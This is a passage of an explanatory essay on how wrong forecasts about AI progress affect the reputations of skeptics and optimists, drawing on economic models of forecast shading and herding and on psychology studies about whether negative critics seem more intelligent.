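# Reputational costs of wrong forecasts about AI progress: skeptics and optimists compared

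## What is at stake for a forecaster who is wrong about AI progress?

Since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s, some forecasters have promised abilities that arrived decades late or have yet to arrive, while others have named limits that new systems then passed, sometimes within a year or two. Many of these forecasters rely on their reputations for their work as researchers, company founders, journalists or newsletter writers, and a failed forecast can damage those reputations. The *reputational payoff* of a forecast is what the forecaster gains or loses from it in esteem, audience, jobs, funding or influence.

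Anyone who relies on public commentary about AI should care whether wrongly predicting a stall hurts a forecaster's reputation as much as promising too much progress. If wrongly predicting a stall does little damage, people will keep predicting stalls however often they fail to come, and the public will hear more such predictions than the evidence warrants. If promising too much does less damage, the public will hear too many optimistic predictions instead.

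### Two kinds of call, four outcomes

A *stagnation call* is a public forecast that AI progress will stop or slow sharply, or that AI will fail to reach a named ability. A *progress call* is a public forecast that AI will soon reach a named ability or advance very fast, whether the speaker welcomes or dreads this.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, according to a review of early AI predictions by the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (2016). It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997. Simon's forecast was a *false alarm*, a prediction of an event that does not happen by the stated time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more accurate, writing in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000.

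The opposite error is a *miss*, where something happens that the forecaster said would not. Ed Zitron, a technology writer and one of the most widely cited AI skeptics, argued in 2024 that chatbots would not get better at avoiding invented facts and that this would keep AI at its 2024 level. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the software engineer Dan Luu judged both the forecast and its reasoning wrong.

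Forecasts of stagnation that come true are harder to identify. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had long argued that making language models bigger would bring diminishing returns. In late 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-5 overdue, the media scholar David Karpf agreed with him in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. But OpenAI was by then getting better results from a different kind of model, o1, so Marcus's forecast held for one ingredient of progress and was little guide to progress overall. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus describes his claim in similarly modest terms, saying that gains had become smaller than those of 2020 to 2022, which is compatible with gains continuing.

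Whether a forecaster was wrong is easier to settle when the forecast has a date and a stated criterion. Without a date, the skeptic is more exposed in principle, because events can only refute the claim that AI will never do something and can only confirm the claim that it one day will. In practice, defenders on both sides treat a failure as a matter of timing. Luu quotes a friend who had seen many commenters excuse Zitron as merely "early". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf predicts that people will still give Hinton full credit if the replacement takes ten or twenty.

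Many old forecasts can now be checked against results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours to complete. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic released a new model on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the benchmark table in the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's score as 41.3%.

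A single result can show that both skeptics and optimists were wrong. Anyone who predicted in October 2025 that agents would still fail at nearly all such projects in November 2026 underestimated progress (a miss), while anyone who predicted that they would complete most of them by then overestimated it (a false alarm). Stronger predictions of progress also remain unmet on other tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

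### Capability, money and danger

Arguments about who was right often mix up several forecasts. In a passage reproduced in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, the journalist Kelsey Piper objects that Zitron simultaneously doubts that AI has uses, that the uses have economic value, that the revenue figures are real, and that the data centers will be built. Piper says he calls so many things impossible that no one can tell which of his claims are plausible.

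Forecasts about AI companies' finances and forecasts about AI capabilities need to be judged separately, because one can be wrong while the other is right. Luu points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could both become worthless and the models they have already built would still change a good deal. A skeptic who foresaw the crash would deserve credit for a financial forecast, but the crash would not vindicate an earlier claim that the models had stopped improving. Likewise, the success of an enthusiast's favorite company would not vindicate a promise of an ability that never appeared.

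A view about AI's dangers need not include a forecast of its capabilities, though people are especially quick to read one into it. The journalist Casey Newton sorted commentators into two camps, those who think AI is fake and those who think it is real and dangerous. Karpf rejects this division because a technology can do harm by not working, and cites ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system that police departments bought at great expense and whose error rate never fell far enough to make it reliable. Worrying about that kind of harm requires no forecast about AI progress. Someone can also make a forecast without sharing the worry about danger. From the New World's *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns* attacks the AI safety movement as unscientific and takes credit for years of predicting diminishing returns. But a person who thinks advanced AI may kill everyone within a decade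 is forecasting progress, and if the forecast is wrong, that person may be relieved but has still raised a false alarm.

### Who does the judging

A forecaster has a separate reputation with each audience. Fellow researchers influence hiring, publication and grants, and they can usually tell a claim about one technique from a claim about the whole field. Journalists decide whom to quote. Funders and investors provide money, and paying readers provide a smaller but steadier income. There is no reason to expect all these groups to punish the same mistake.

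Investors are the clearest case of an audience that may tolerate false alarms, because they can do very well out of a forecast that fails, unlike a hospital that had stopped training radiologists on Hinton's advice. Karpf calls the grand promises of technology executives "load-bearing predictions" because they are meant to bring in money and talent. Elon Musk, for example, has said for over a decade that fully self-driving cars are about to arrive. If Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, builds a hugely profitable company that never "solves all of physics", as he has said its AI will, investors will not ask for their money back.

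Among critics of AI, writers lose esteem for being optimistic about it. The education-technology critic Audrey Watters, in the newsletter piece *The Booster Shot*, compares arguing with AI enthusiasts to arguing with "addicts or cultists". The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2025), who otherwise admires Watters, quotes the line with dismay in *The ugly pathologisation of 'AI boosters'* and gives the spread of such talk as one of many reasons for leaving the social network Bluesky.

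A single statement can raise a forecaster's standing with some people and lower it with others. Luu looked at reactions to an interview in which Zitron denied that models had improved and the interviewer pushed back. The top comments under the video sided with Zitron and accused the interviewer of bias or ignorance, but a friend of Luu's had stopped listening partway through, seeing no point in continuing. Luu's survey of comments was informal, and commenters are not a representative sample of viewers. Still, the example suggests that measuring a forecaster's losses with only one audience can give a misleading picture of their reputation.

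### Three rival claims

One view is that the public too easily forgives forecasters who wrongly predict that AI progress will stall. According to Karpf, Newton argues that skeptics retreat from one limit to the next, saying that AI can handle text but not images, then images but not video, without ever admitting how fast AI is improving. Luu describes how, when the predicted halt does not come, the forecaster makes a similar prediction with a later date and loyal readers accept it.

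Skeptics answer that their accusers are refuting a claim they never made. Marcus insists that none of them ever denied there were gains. That defense works better for Marcus than for the group, since Zitron wrote in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". Luu's account faces a more serious objection as evidence that skeptics in particular face few consequences, because Luu says the same of Kurzweil, whose admirers cite an accuracy rate of 86% for a set of predictions that Luu scored at 7%. On that evidence, followers forgive wrong forecasts from both skeptics and optimists.

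The opposing view is that skeptics face the harsher standard. Its best-known statement is Zitron's newsletter *How to Argue with an AI Booster*, which was circulating by early September 2025. Zitron sees a "massive double standard" between people perceived as skeptics and people perceived as optimists. In Zitron's view, skeptics must answer endless objections, each of which opponents treat as fatal, while an optimist can base a *New York Times* feature on a document like *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, and nobody objects. Zitron adds that enthusiasts get panel invitations and access to executives, and are "in general better-treated than any critic".

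In the blog post *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, the software developer Glyph (2026) describes arguments with AI enthusiasts so frequent and upsetting that Glyph wrote rules for anyone who wants to start another. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer accuses a writer who analyzes every other subject carefully of asserting, with almost no argument, that AI will make medicine obsolete.

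These accounts mostly describe the burden of argument before anyone knows who is right, rather than the penalty for being wrong. A skeptic could face tougher questions at the outset and still lose less when the forecast fails. Zitron and Glyph are also not in a position to see the hostility directed at the other side, some of which Carrigan describes. Karpf comes closer to the question of penalties by asking "whose predictions deserve a little leeway?" Karpf thinks Newton excuses optimists because they are trying to build something and because everyone expects founders to exaggerate. Karpf would instead give less leeway to predictions backed by more powerful people or institutions. But that is a proposal about how people should judge forecasts, and Karpf's evidence that they now judge differently consists of a few famous names.

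A third view is that it hardly matters whether a forecaster was too skeptical or too optimistic. Michał Zalewski, a computer security researcher whom Luu quotes, holds that the surest way to gain a large following is to take positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt". People who say that AI has some merit and some hype get few podcast invitations, and they are either ignored or scorned by both camps. Provocative opinions attract attention, which encourages stronger opinions, until the opinion becomes a personal brand that its owner can no longer risk changing.

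Luu thinks Zalewski is right about the incentives but doubts that they are overwhelming. Luu's own blog avoids extreme positions and had 610,000 unique visitors in a month, though an unknown share were bots. Luu guesses that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI in a measured style, has more readers among programmers than Zitron does, and Willison appears to live on sponsorships. Zalewski's argument is about winning a mass audience, and a researcher hoping for tenure or a forecaster hoping for a grant may face quite different incentives.

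### What unequal costs would look like

The three claims lead to different predictions. Suppose two forecasters have similar standing with the same audience. One very confidently predicts that AI will not reach some ability by a certain date, the other predicts just as confidently that it will reach a different ability by then, and both are wrong by a similar margin. If people forgive predictions of stagnation too easily, the first forecaster loses less standing. If people hold skeptics to a harsher standard, the first loses more. If Zalewski is right, the two fare about equally, and a cautious colleague who came closer to the truth than either may well have the smallest following of the three.

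Evidence that skeptics and optimists are treated unequally would have to show that similar errors, made with equal confidence and equally easy to check, led to greater losses for one group than the other. Zitron, Karpf and Luu offer testimony and individual cases, which fall well short of this. Zitron and Musk, for instance, differ in wealth, fame and the kind of audience each needs as well as in the direction of their errors, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of direction.

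Even a careful comparison of how wrong forecasts affect skeptics' and optimists' reputations would be difficult. Only one side can be wrong on any single question, so a researcher needs at least two questions, one that the skeptics got wrong and one that the optimists did. The researcher must then decide whether the mistakes were equally bad, such as whether predicting an ability ten years too soon is worse than denying one that arrives the next year. Growing public interest also makes reputational damage harder to measure. A writer whose readership doubles after a failed forecast may still have been hurt by it if the readership of similar writers who made no such mistake tripled.

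Forecasters can also respond to being wrong by making fewer dated predictions. After some of his dated predictions had failed, Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found fewer dated statements from then on. Such a forecaster drops out of any study limited to checkable forecasts, just when the consequences of being wrong may have started to influence what they are willing to say.

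## When does an expert gain by shading a forecast?

Forecasters *shade* a forecast when they announce something other than what they believe. Economists have studied shading mostly among investment managers, business economists and stock analysts, whose pay depends partly on how well informed they seem. Their models explain why these people sometimes make similar forecasts and sometimes make very different ones. The algebra that follows shows how unequal penalties could push public forecasts about AI toward a stall or a breakthrough.

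If audiences drop forecasters whose honest opinions hurt their reputations, the ones who remain will look as if they had shaded their forecasts, even if nobody lied.

### Safety in the crowd

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He was describing long-term investors, who get little mercy when they fail and whose success only confirms people's belief that they are rash.

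Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how a concern for reputation can make imitation rational. In their model, two managers decide, one after the other, whether to invest in a risky project. Smart managers receive a useful hint about the project and dumb ones receive noise, but neither manager knows which type they are. The crucial assumption is that smart managers "observe a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides). Two smart managers therefore always agree, so if the managers disagree, at least one of them is dumb.

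Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that half of all managers are smart, that half of all projects succeed, and that a smart manager's hint is right 60% of the time and a dumb one's 50%. Observers assume that both managers follow their own hints, and they rate the second manager once they know how the project went:

| The second manager | Chance that the second manager is smart |
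|---|---|
| agreed with the first and was right | 62% |
| agreed with the first and was wrong | 57% |
| disagreed with the first and was right | 40% |
| disagreed with the first and was wrong | 27% |

Keynes's remark is true here, since a manager who fails along with others ends up with a better reputation than one who succeeds alone. It stops being true once smart managers are right more than 75% of the time, because being wrong is then stronger evidence that a manager is dumb than disagreeing is. Even then, a second manager whose hint contradicts the first manager's choice does better on average by copying that choice.

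Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding does not generally depend on smart managers making the same mistakes, as Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. Suppose the first manager's choice has made success look likely. A second manager with discouraging evidence then expects that a pessimistic forecast would probably prove wrong, and being wrong looks dumb whether or not others are wrong too. If enough managers decide in turn, one eventually ignores their own evidence, and everyone after them does the same. Researchers who doubt a consensus about AI could therefore stay silent even if each researcher had independent evidence.

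Even a forecaster who never sees a colleague's forecast can have a reason to shade their own toward received opinion. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows this for numerical forecasts, such as the date when AI will gain some ability. Suppose received opinion points to 2040, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 2035. Observers who take that forecast as honest will infer that the private evidence pointed to 2030, and will judge the forecaster's talent by how close 2030 is to the truth. But the forecaster expects the truth to lie around 2035, so they would look better if observers thought their evidence had pointed there. They can give that impression by announcing a date halfway between 2035 and 2040, as an honest forecaster with that evidence would.

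Shading a forecast stops working once observers recognize it. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasts then have no consistent bias toward prevailing opinion but become less precise, so experts convey less information because they want to look well informed. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this kind of model in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. As the theory predicts, participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when their evaluators assumed reports were truthful. The experiment also found two patterns that the standard theory does not predict.

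All of these models depend on how far a forecast departs from prevailing opinion, not on whether it is pessimistic or optimistic. The safe forecast therefore varies with the expert's colleagues. Predicting stagnation is safe among people who expect progress in language models to stall, while predicting progress is safe at a company whose staff expect to automate their own jobs within a few years.

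### Standing out

Rewards sometimes go only to the best forecaster. The *Wall Street Journal* ranks the economists in its survey, and the winner gets publicity. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in a winner-take-all contest, an honest forecast has the best chance of being right but may leave the forecaster sharing the prize with many others. Contestants therefore put more weight on their private evidence than it deserves. The forecaster in the example above would announce a date earlier than 2035.

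The studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite favor the contest theory. Unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low, as expected if forecasters were exaggerating their differences. Forecasters probably feel both reputational and competitive pressure, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two with outright bias in one model.

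Publicity rewards forecasters much as a contest does. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) distinguishes intensive users of forecasts, who monitor performance closely, from occasional users, who go to whoever did best last time. In an earlier version's model, a forecaster loses pay for inaccuracy and earns a bonus for being exactly right, shared with everyone who made the same forecast. Forecasters all announce the same expected value if only accuracy counts, but if only publicity counts, they spread out until the share predicting each outcome equals its probability.

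Suppose 100 forecasters all agree that AI progress has a 20% chance of stalling next year, and those who predict correctly split a prize equally. If 20 of them predict a stall, each has a 20% chance of winning a twentieth of the prize, for an expected share of 1%. Each of the 80 who predict progress has an 80% chance of winning an eightieth, which is also an expected share of 1%, so nobody gains by switching. Some forecasters could therefore regularly predict stagnation, and others wildly fast progress, even if none of them thinks either outcome is likely.

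Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth in the coming year, which 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts for internal planning, to care most about accuracy, and independent forecasters to care most about publicity. The corporations strayed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points on average and the independents by 0.82. The independents also had the largest errors, so straying did not make forecasters more accurate. Of the 38 firms with long enough records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period.

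The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasters strayed from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they went above or below it. Publicity seems to have moved these economists further from the consensus without making them more pessimistic or optimistic. Laster and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. They did not observe anyone's pay, and independent forecasters may simply have more unusual opinions or more confidence in them. The economists Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann had already suggested that forecasters give the consensus too little weight because they are overconfident.

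Laster and colleagues note that Owen Lamont, studying a *Business Week* survey, found that forecasters whose firms were named after them tended to make unconventional forecasts. Many of the best-known commentators on AI now publish newsletters under their own names and may have similar reasons to stand out, though Lamont studied only economists.

### When a correct bold call is a bad sign

A bold forecast that comes true can make a career, but Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that such a forecast should often count against the forecaster. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, they reasoned that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a hunch or a single striking fact predict them far more often, and so make more of the extreme forecasts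 that come true.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an extreme event happens in one year out of ten. Eighty careful forecasters each predict one in 1% of years, and half of those predictions are correct. Twenty reckless forecasters each predict one in half of all years, more or less at random, and a tenth of those predictions are correct. In an average year, the careful group makes 0.4 correct extreme predictions and the reckless group makes one. The reckless fifth of the profession therefore makes more than 70% of the correct extreme predictions, even though an extreme prediction from a careful forecaster is five times as likely to come true.

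Denrell and Fang tested the idea on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, reports that they used roughly 50 economists' forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005, and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse overall records. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that this analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

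Another of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, ranked first in the survey for 2005. Sohn had visited a company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, concluded that people must have money to spend, and raised the forecasts for growth and inflation. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

The study covers only three years, ending before the 2008 financial crisis, the kind of event for which people most value a bold warning. It gives little reason to ignore someone whose bold forecasts rest on an argument others can examine. It does suggest that one correct bold forecast is weak evidence of skill, though audiences seem to treat it as strong evidence. Denrell reports that in follow-up laboratory studies, people remembered wild bets that succeeded, although those who made them were on average the worst predictors.

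The economist Nouriel Roubini warned in 2006 of a housing bust and a nasty recession, and became famous when both happened. Keohane lists several of his later forecasts that failed, including one in March 2009 that the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year. The index ended the year above 1,115. Journalists and governments were still seeking him out in 2011.

People who judge forecasters only after dramatic events make a related mistake. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this habit is bound to discredit skillful forecasters when outcomes are hard to predict, because whoever always predicts something dramatic will look best when something dramatic happens. Denrell gives the example of people who thought Elvis Presley or the Beatles unlikely to succeed. Their judgment was probably sensible given the evidence they had, but people dug up their words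 afterward. Habitual enthusiasts will likewise look wise after an AI breakthrough and careful doubters foolish, while a crash in AI stocks will bring habitual doubters credit even if it has little to do with what AI can do.

### The threshold for a progress call

The analysis so far has considered how far an error is from what others say, but not its direction. To include direction, suppose a forecaster must announce either that AI will reach some ability by a given year (a progress call) or that it will not (a stagnation call). Let P be the expected reputational damage from a wrong progress call, which is the chance that people notice the error multiplied by the damage if they do. Let S be the same quantity for a wrong stagnation call. Let q be the probability the forecaster privately assigns to AI reaching the ability in time.

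A progress call turns out wrong with probability 1 − q, so on average it costs (1 − q)P. A stagnation call turns out wrong with probability q and costs qS on average. The progress call is the cheaper of the two when

(1 − q)P < qS, or equivalently q > P/(P + S).

If the two errors harm the forecaster equally, the threshold is 50% and the forecaster announces the likelier outcome. This holds whether the harm is severe or slight, because only the ratio of P to S matters. To tell whether skeptics have a reason to shade their forecasts, one would therefore have to know how much both skeptics and optimists suffer for their mistakes.

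In an example with invented numbers, a wrong forecast does 10 units of reputational damage if people notice it. They notice 80% of wrong progress predictions, which carry dates, but only 30% of wrong stagnation predictions, which do not. The expected damage is then 8 units for a wrong progress prediction (P) and 3 for a wrong stagnation prediction (S), so the threshold for predicting progress is 8/11, or about 73%. A forecaster who thinks it 70% likely that AI will reach the ability still does better to predict that it won't, because the expected damage is 2.1 units rather than 2.4.

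The gap in this example comes entirely from the dates. If both calls carried a date and people noticed 80% of the errors in each direction, the threshold would return to 50%. If stagnation calls were dated and progress calls were vague, it would fall to 27%, and someone who thought the ability fairly unlikely would gain by predicting it. Luu observed that Zitron made fewer dated statements after some had failed, as one would expect of a forecaster trying to lower S, but an optimist can lower P in the same way.

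Herding can reduce the damage from a wrong forecast. If forecasts of stagnation are so common in some circle that a shared error does only 5 units of damage instead of 10, S drops to 1.5 and the threshold rises to 84%. A minority who expected rapid progress would then need to be very sure before saying so.

A forecaster can often avoid the choice by saying nothing or by stating a probability. Saying "70%" gives critics less to attack. A proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, would remove the reason to shade it. But podcast hosts are more likely to ask whether AI will do something than how likely it is.

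### Which date to announce

Many arguments about AI concern when an ability will arrive rather than whether it will. Suppose a forecaster loses a units of reputation for each year the announced date is too early, and b units for each year it is too late. Making the date a year later saves a if the ability has still not arrived by then, and loses b if it has. The forecaster should keep making the date later until the expected gain and loss balance, which happens when the probability that the ability will have arrived by that date equals a/(a + b). This date is the a/(a + b) *quantile* of the forecaster's beliefs about when the ability will arrive.

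When the penalties a and b are equal, the best date is the median, the date by which the forecaster sees an even chance that the ability will have arrived. Laster and colleagues mention this case in a footnote, saying that a penalty proportional to the size of the error pulls forecasts toward the median. If a is 3 and b is 1, the best date is the 75th percentile.

A forecaster might give an AI ability a 25% chance of arriving by 2029, 50% by 2032 and 75% by 2040. If the penalty for predicting a year too early equals the penalty for predicting a year too late, the forecaster announces 2032. If the penalty for being early is three times as large, the announced date becomes 2040. If the penalty for being late is three times as large, perhaps because investors lose interest in anything far off, it becomes 2029. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore announce dates eleven years apart,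 and listeners would think they deeply disagreed about the technology.

The rule gives no best date if the forecaster thinks the chance that the ability never arrives is above 25%. No date then reaches the 75th percentile, so with penalties of 3 and 1, naming a later date always lowers the expected penalty. The public would find it hard to distinguish such a forecast from a prediction of stagnation, although the forecaster may think AI is more likely than not to gain the ability.

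Real penalties probably don't grow by the same amount with each additional year of error. A forecaster who is twenty years too early may look little worse than one who is ten years too early, because much of the audience has stopped paying attention by then. That would weaken the incentive to give late dates among people who expect a long wait.

### When boldness pays in advance

The calculation changes when a forecast brings rewards before anyone knows whether it is right. Let A be the value of the extra attention, funding or recruits that a progress call attracts compared with a stagnation call. Subtracting A from the cost of the progress call lowers the threshold to (P − A)/(P + S).

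In the running example, with P at 8 and S at 3, an advantage of 4 units lowers the threshold from 73% to 36%. An advantage of 8 lowers it to zero, so the forecaster's best choice is to promise the ability however unlikely it seems. A founder raising money may be in roughly this position, which fits Karpf's description of executives' promises as "load-bearing".

Stagnation calls can also bring attention. If they attracted just 3 units more attention than progress calls, the threshold would reach 100%, and the forecaster would gain by predicting a stall, however much they doubted it. It takes less extra attention to tip the forecaster toward stagnation calls than toward progress calls because wrong stagnation calls carry the smaller penalty in the example.

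Laster and colleagues describe a version of this that they call the "Rolodex hypothesis", after the card file where journalists once kept their contacts. A reporter who wants a range of opinions needs someone reliably gloomy and someone reliably cheerful, and will keep calling both whether or not they are right. Forecasters in Laster and colleagues' own model must at least be right occasionally, but under the Rolodex hypothesis being extreme is enough. If the hypothesis holds, the same people should stray from the consensus in the same direction year after year. This could be checked for AI commentators if their forecasts were clear enough to compare with a consensus.

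Rewards for being right also matter. If correctly predicting progress brought 10 units of fame and correctly predicting stagnation brought none, the threshold in the original example would fall from 73% to 38%. If the rewards were reversed, it would rise to 86%. Denrell and Fang's work suggests that such rewards go mainly to forecasts that surprised people, so which forecast would earn more would again depend on what the audience expected.

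Applying any of this to AI requires knowing how often people notice a wrong call of each kind, how much that then harms the forecaster, and how much attention or money the call first brought in. The economists did not set out to measure these things, and even for economic growth, Laster and colleagues inferred the incentives from the forecasts and the type of employer. How often people notice may be the easiest to estimate. A researcher could draw a random sample of old AI forecasts that failed in each direction and count how many anyone publicly followed up. The harm is harder to estimate because researchers would have to measure it separately for each audience.

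## Does a pessimistic judgment make the speaker look more intelligent?

People begin to judge a forecaster when they hear the forecast, which may be years before they can know whether it was right. If they mistake pessimism for intelligence, a forecaster immediately gains their admiration by predicting that AI progress will stall. This could tempt forecasters to predict a stall even when continued progress looks more likely.

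The suspicion that pessimism makes people seem wise is an old one. On May 2, 1828, the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued at the London Debating Society that human beings can improve greatly. He said he had noticed that "the man who despairs when others hope", rather than someone who hopes when others despair, "is admired by a large class of persons as a sage". Mill was not neutral, because he was describing his opponents in the debate. He suspected that many of them called improvement impossible to avoid a duty to help with it.

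Mill also thought that pessimists did not deserve this admiration. He said that people who pride themselves on knowing the world constantly expect more dishonesty and foolishness than they find, and that they correct this mistake less readily than naive people correct the opposite one. Psychologists have since tested versions of both claims, though they studied book reviewers and cynics rather than forecasters.

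### Harsh critics

The best-known experiments are in *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983) by the psychologist Teresa Amabile. The Dish (2014) published her account of one of them. She took two book reviews that the same critic had written for a single issue of *The New York Times*, removed the critic's name, and changed the wording to make a positive and a negative version of each. She then showed excerpts to 55 students, roughly half of them women, and asked how intelligent the reviewer was. The students thought the negative reviewer was smarter "by a lot", in her words, and most also thought the negative reviewer was more competent.

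Although the students admired the harsh reviewer, they also found that reviewer crueler and less warm. According to the paper's abstract, partly reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent than positive people*, negative reviewers were significantly less likeable. Amabile also acknowledged in the abstract that earlier research had apparently contradicted her results, and contrasted her method with the earlier one.

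Editing the same reviews into positive and negative versions helped keep differences between writers from affecting the result. But 55 students are a small sample, and they knew the reviewer only from a few paragraphs. Most people who hear an AI forecast from a well-known commentator already have an opinion of that person's intelligence, so the forecast's tone may matter much less.

If criticism makes people look clever, those who worry about looking stupid have a reason to criticize. *Brilliant and Benevolent* (Berg, 2020) describes two experiments by Amabile and Ann Glazebrook, published in 1982, that support this. People judged others' ideas more harshly when the experimenters had made them feel insecure about their intellectual standing, and also when they expected an audience of higher status than themselves. Berg calls the temptation to tear down other people's ideas the "cruelty incentive"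 and points out that tearing down ideas takes much less effort than coming up with good ones.

A critic who judges harshly to look intelligent may believe the judgment. *Trying to create an impression can alter your perception of others* (Jarrett, 2010) reports five experiments in which Bryan Gibson and Elizabeth Poposki had undergraduates watch a short film and discuss it over a webcam with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers. Half the participants were told to try to display a particular quality, such as being smart, and they came to think that the other student had less of it. The two exchanges lasted only 15 and 8 seconds, so the other student had almost no time to make a bad impression.

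Gibson and Poposki's participants judged a person rather than an idea or a forecast. But if the same thing happens among commentators, someone anxious to look clever may sincerely come to think that the optimists are fools. That commentator would believe the forecast they announced, so they would not be shading it in the economists' sense.

### When readers expect praise

*Are Critics More Credible* (Kim and Goodman, 2023) reports a long series of experiments in which people usually trusted negative reviewers less than positive ones. In one, 347 undergraduates read either a one-star or a five-star review of a blender and rated the reviewer's credibility, which combines expertise and trustworthiness. The negative reviewer averaged 3.60 and the positive reviewer 4.31, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. The gap was much smaller for wine, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and in one study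 where the product was a scale, it was not statistically significant.

Kim and Goodman think the reason is that most reviews are favorable, so a complaint surprises readers, who explain it by doubting the reviewer. On the review site Yelp, 68% of reviews give four or five stars. To test this explanation, they changed what readers expected. When 200 online participants read about a vacuum cleaner, the negative reviewer scored well below the positive one under ordinary conditions (3.60 against 4.41), but not when participants had little reason to expect a good review (4.22 against 4.07, a difference that could easily be chance). In another experiment, critics of batteries and chocolates lost credibility, while critics of public parking and the motor vehicle bureau did not.

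Even readers who expected bad reviews trusted positive and negative reviewers about equally, whereas Amabile's students thought the harsh reviewer clearly smarter. This may be because Kim and Goodman's measure includes trustworthiness, and people may think a critic clever without trusting them. But Kim and Goodman report that negative reviewers also seemed less expert. Another possible explanation is that a book review lets its author display intelligence, while a blender review mostly tells readers whether the blender works. *The New York Times* also chooses its reviewers, whereas anyone can review a blender. Neither set of experiments can show which of these differences matters.

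Mill's sage is admired for despairing while everyone else hopes, but Kim and Goodman's reviewers lost credibility by doing something close to this. Perhaps people enjoy dissent from a recognized thinker but distrust it from a stranger. According to Rice Business' *Here's How Social Pressures Shape Online Product Evaluations*, research by Minjae Kim and Daniel DellaPosta indicates that reviewers balance agreeing with the majority against departing from it, so as to look "legitimate yet skillful". Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasters face much the same choice between staying near prevailing opinion and standing out.

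If expectations matter as much in arguments about AI, the same skeptical remark could damage a speaker at a company's product launch and do no harm on a website where most people already dislike AI. An optimist addressing critics of AI could also lose credibility. In both experiments that varied expectations, positive reviewers scored about a third of a point lower where readers expected little than where they expected praise, though nobody in these experiments was reading about AI.

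### The cynical genius illusion

Cynicism is the belief that people act only from self-interest, even when they seem to be doing good. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) asked whether people think cynics are more intelligent and whether cynics really are.

Their first group of participants read about two people, one who believed that most people are selfish and would cheat if it paid, and one with an idealistic view of human nature. Participants chose which of the two should do each of a list of tasks. Some tasks were intellectual, such as solving a math problem or proofreading a college essay, while others were social, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. Three more groups did similar exercises, with these results:

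| Participants | Preference for the cynic, intellectual tasks | Preference for the cynic, social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 195 Americans | 70% | 6% |
| 190 Americans | 56% | not asked |
| 137 German students | 62% | 13% |
| 152 British adults | 56% | 22% |

The British adults could ask for any mixture of the two people rather than having to choose one. A figure of 50% would mean no preference. On average, they wanted someone only slightly more cynical than an even blend for intellectual work.

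Stavrova and Ehlebracht made two changes for the second American group, either of which could have contributed to the drop from 70% to 56%. They replaced the word "idealistic" with "positive", because an idealist may sound gullible, and removed the social tasks, which might have exaggerated the contrast. Some of the first group's apparent admiration for cynics may therefore have been a low opinion of idealists. Similarly, people who hear an AI company's founder promise to cure every disease may think the founder naive without thinking the skeptics especially bright.

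Cynics did worse on actual tests. Among 9,197 German adults, those who scored higher on a combined measure of reasoning, reading, mathematics, science and computer skills tended to be less cynical (a correlation of −0.25). Among 879 young Germans, those who scored higher at age 16 to 18 tended to be less cynical one to seven years later (−0.17). In surveys of 192,115 people in 30 countries, cynicism had an average correlation of −0.16 with both literacy and numeracy, and −0.19 with education.

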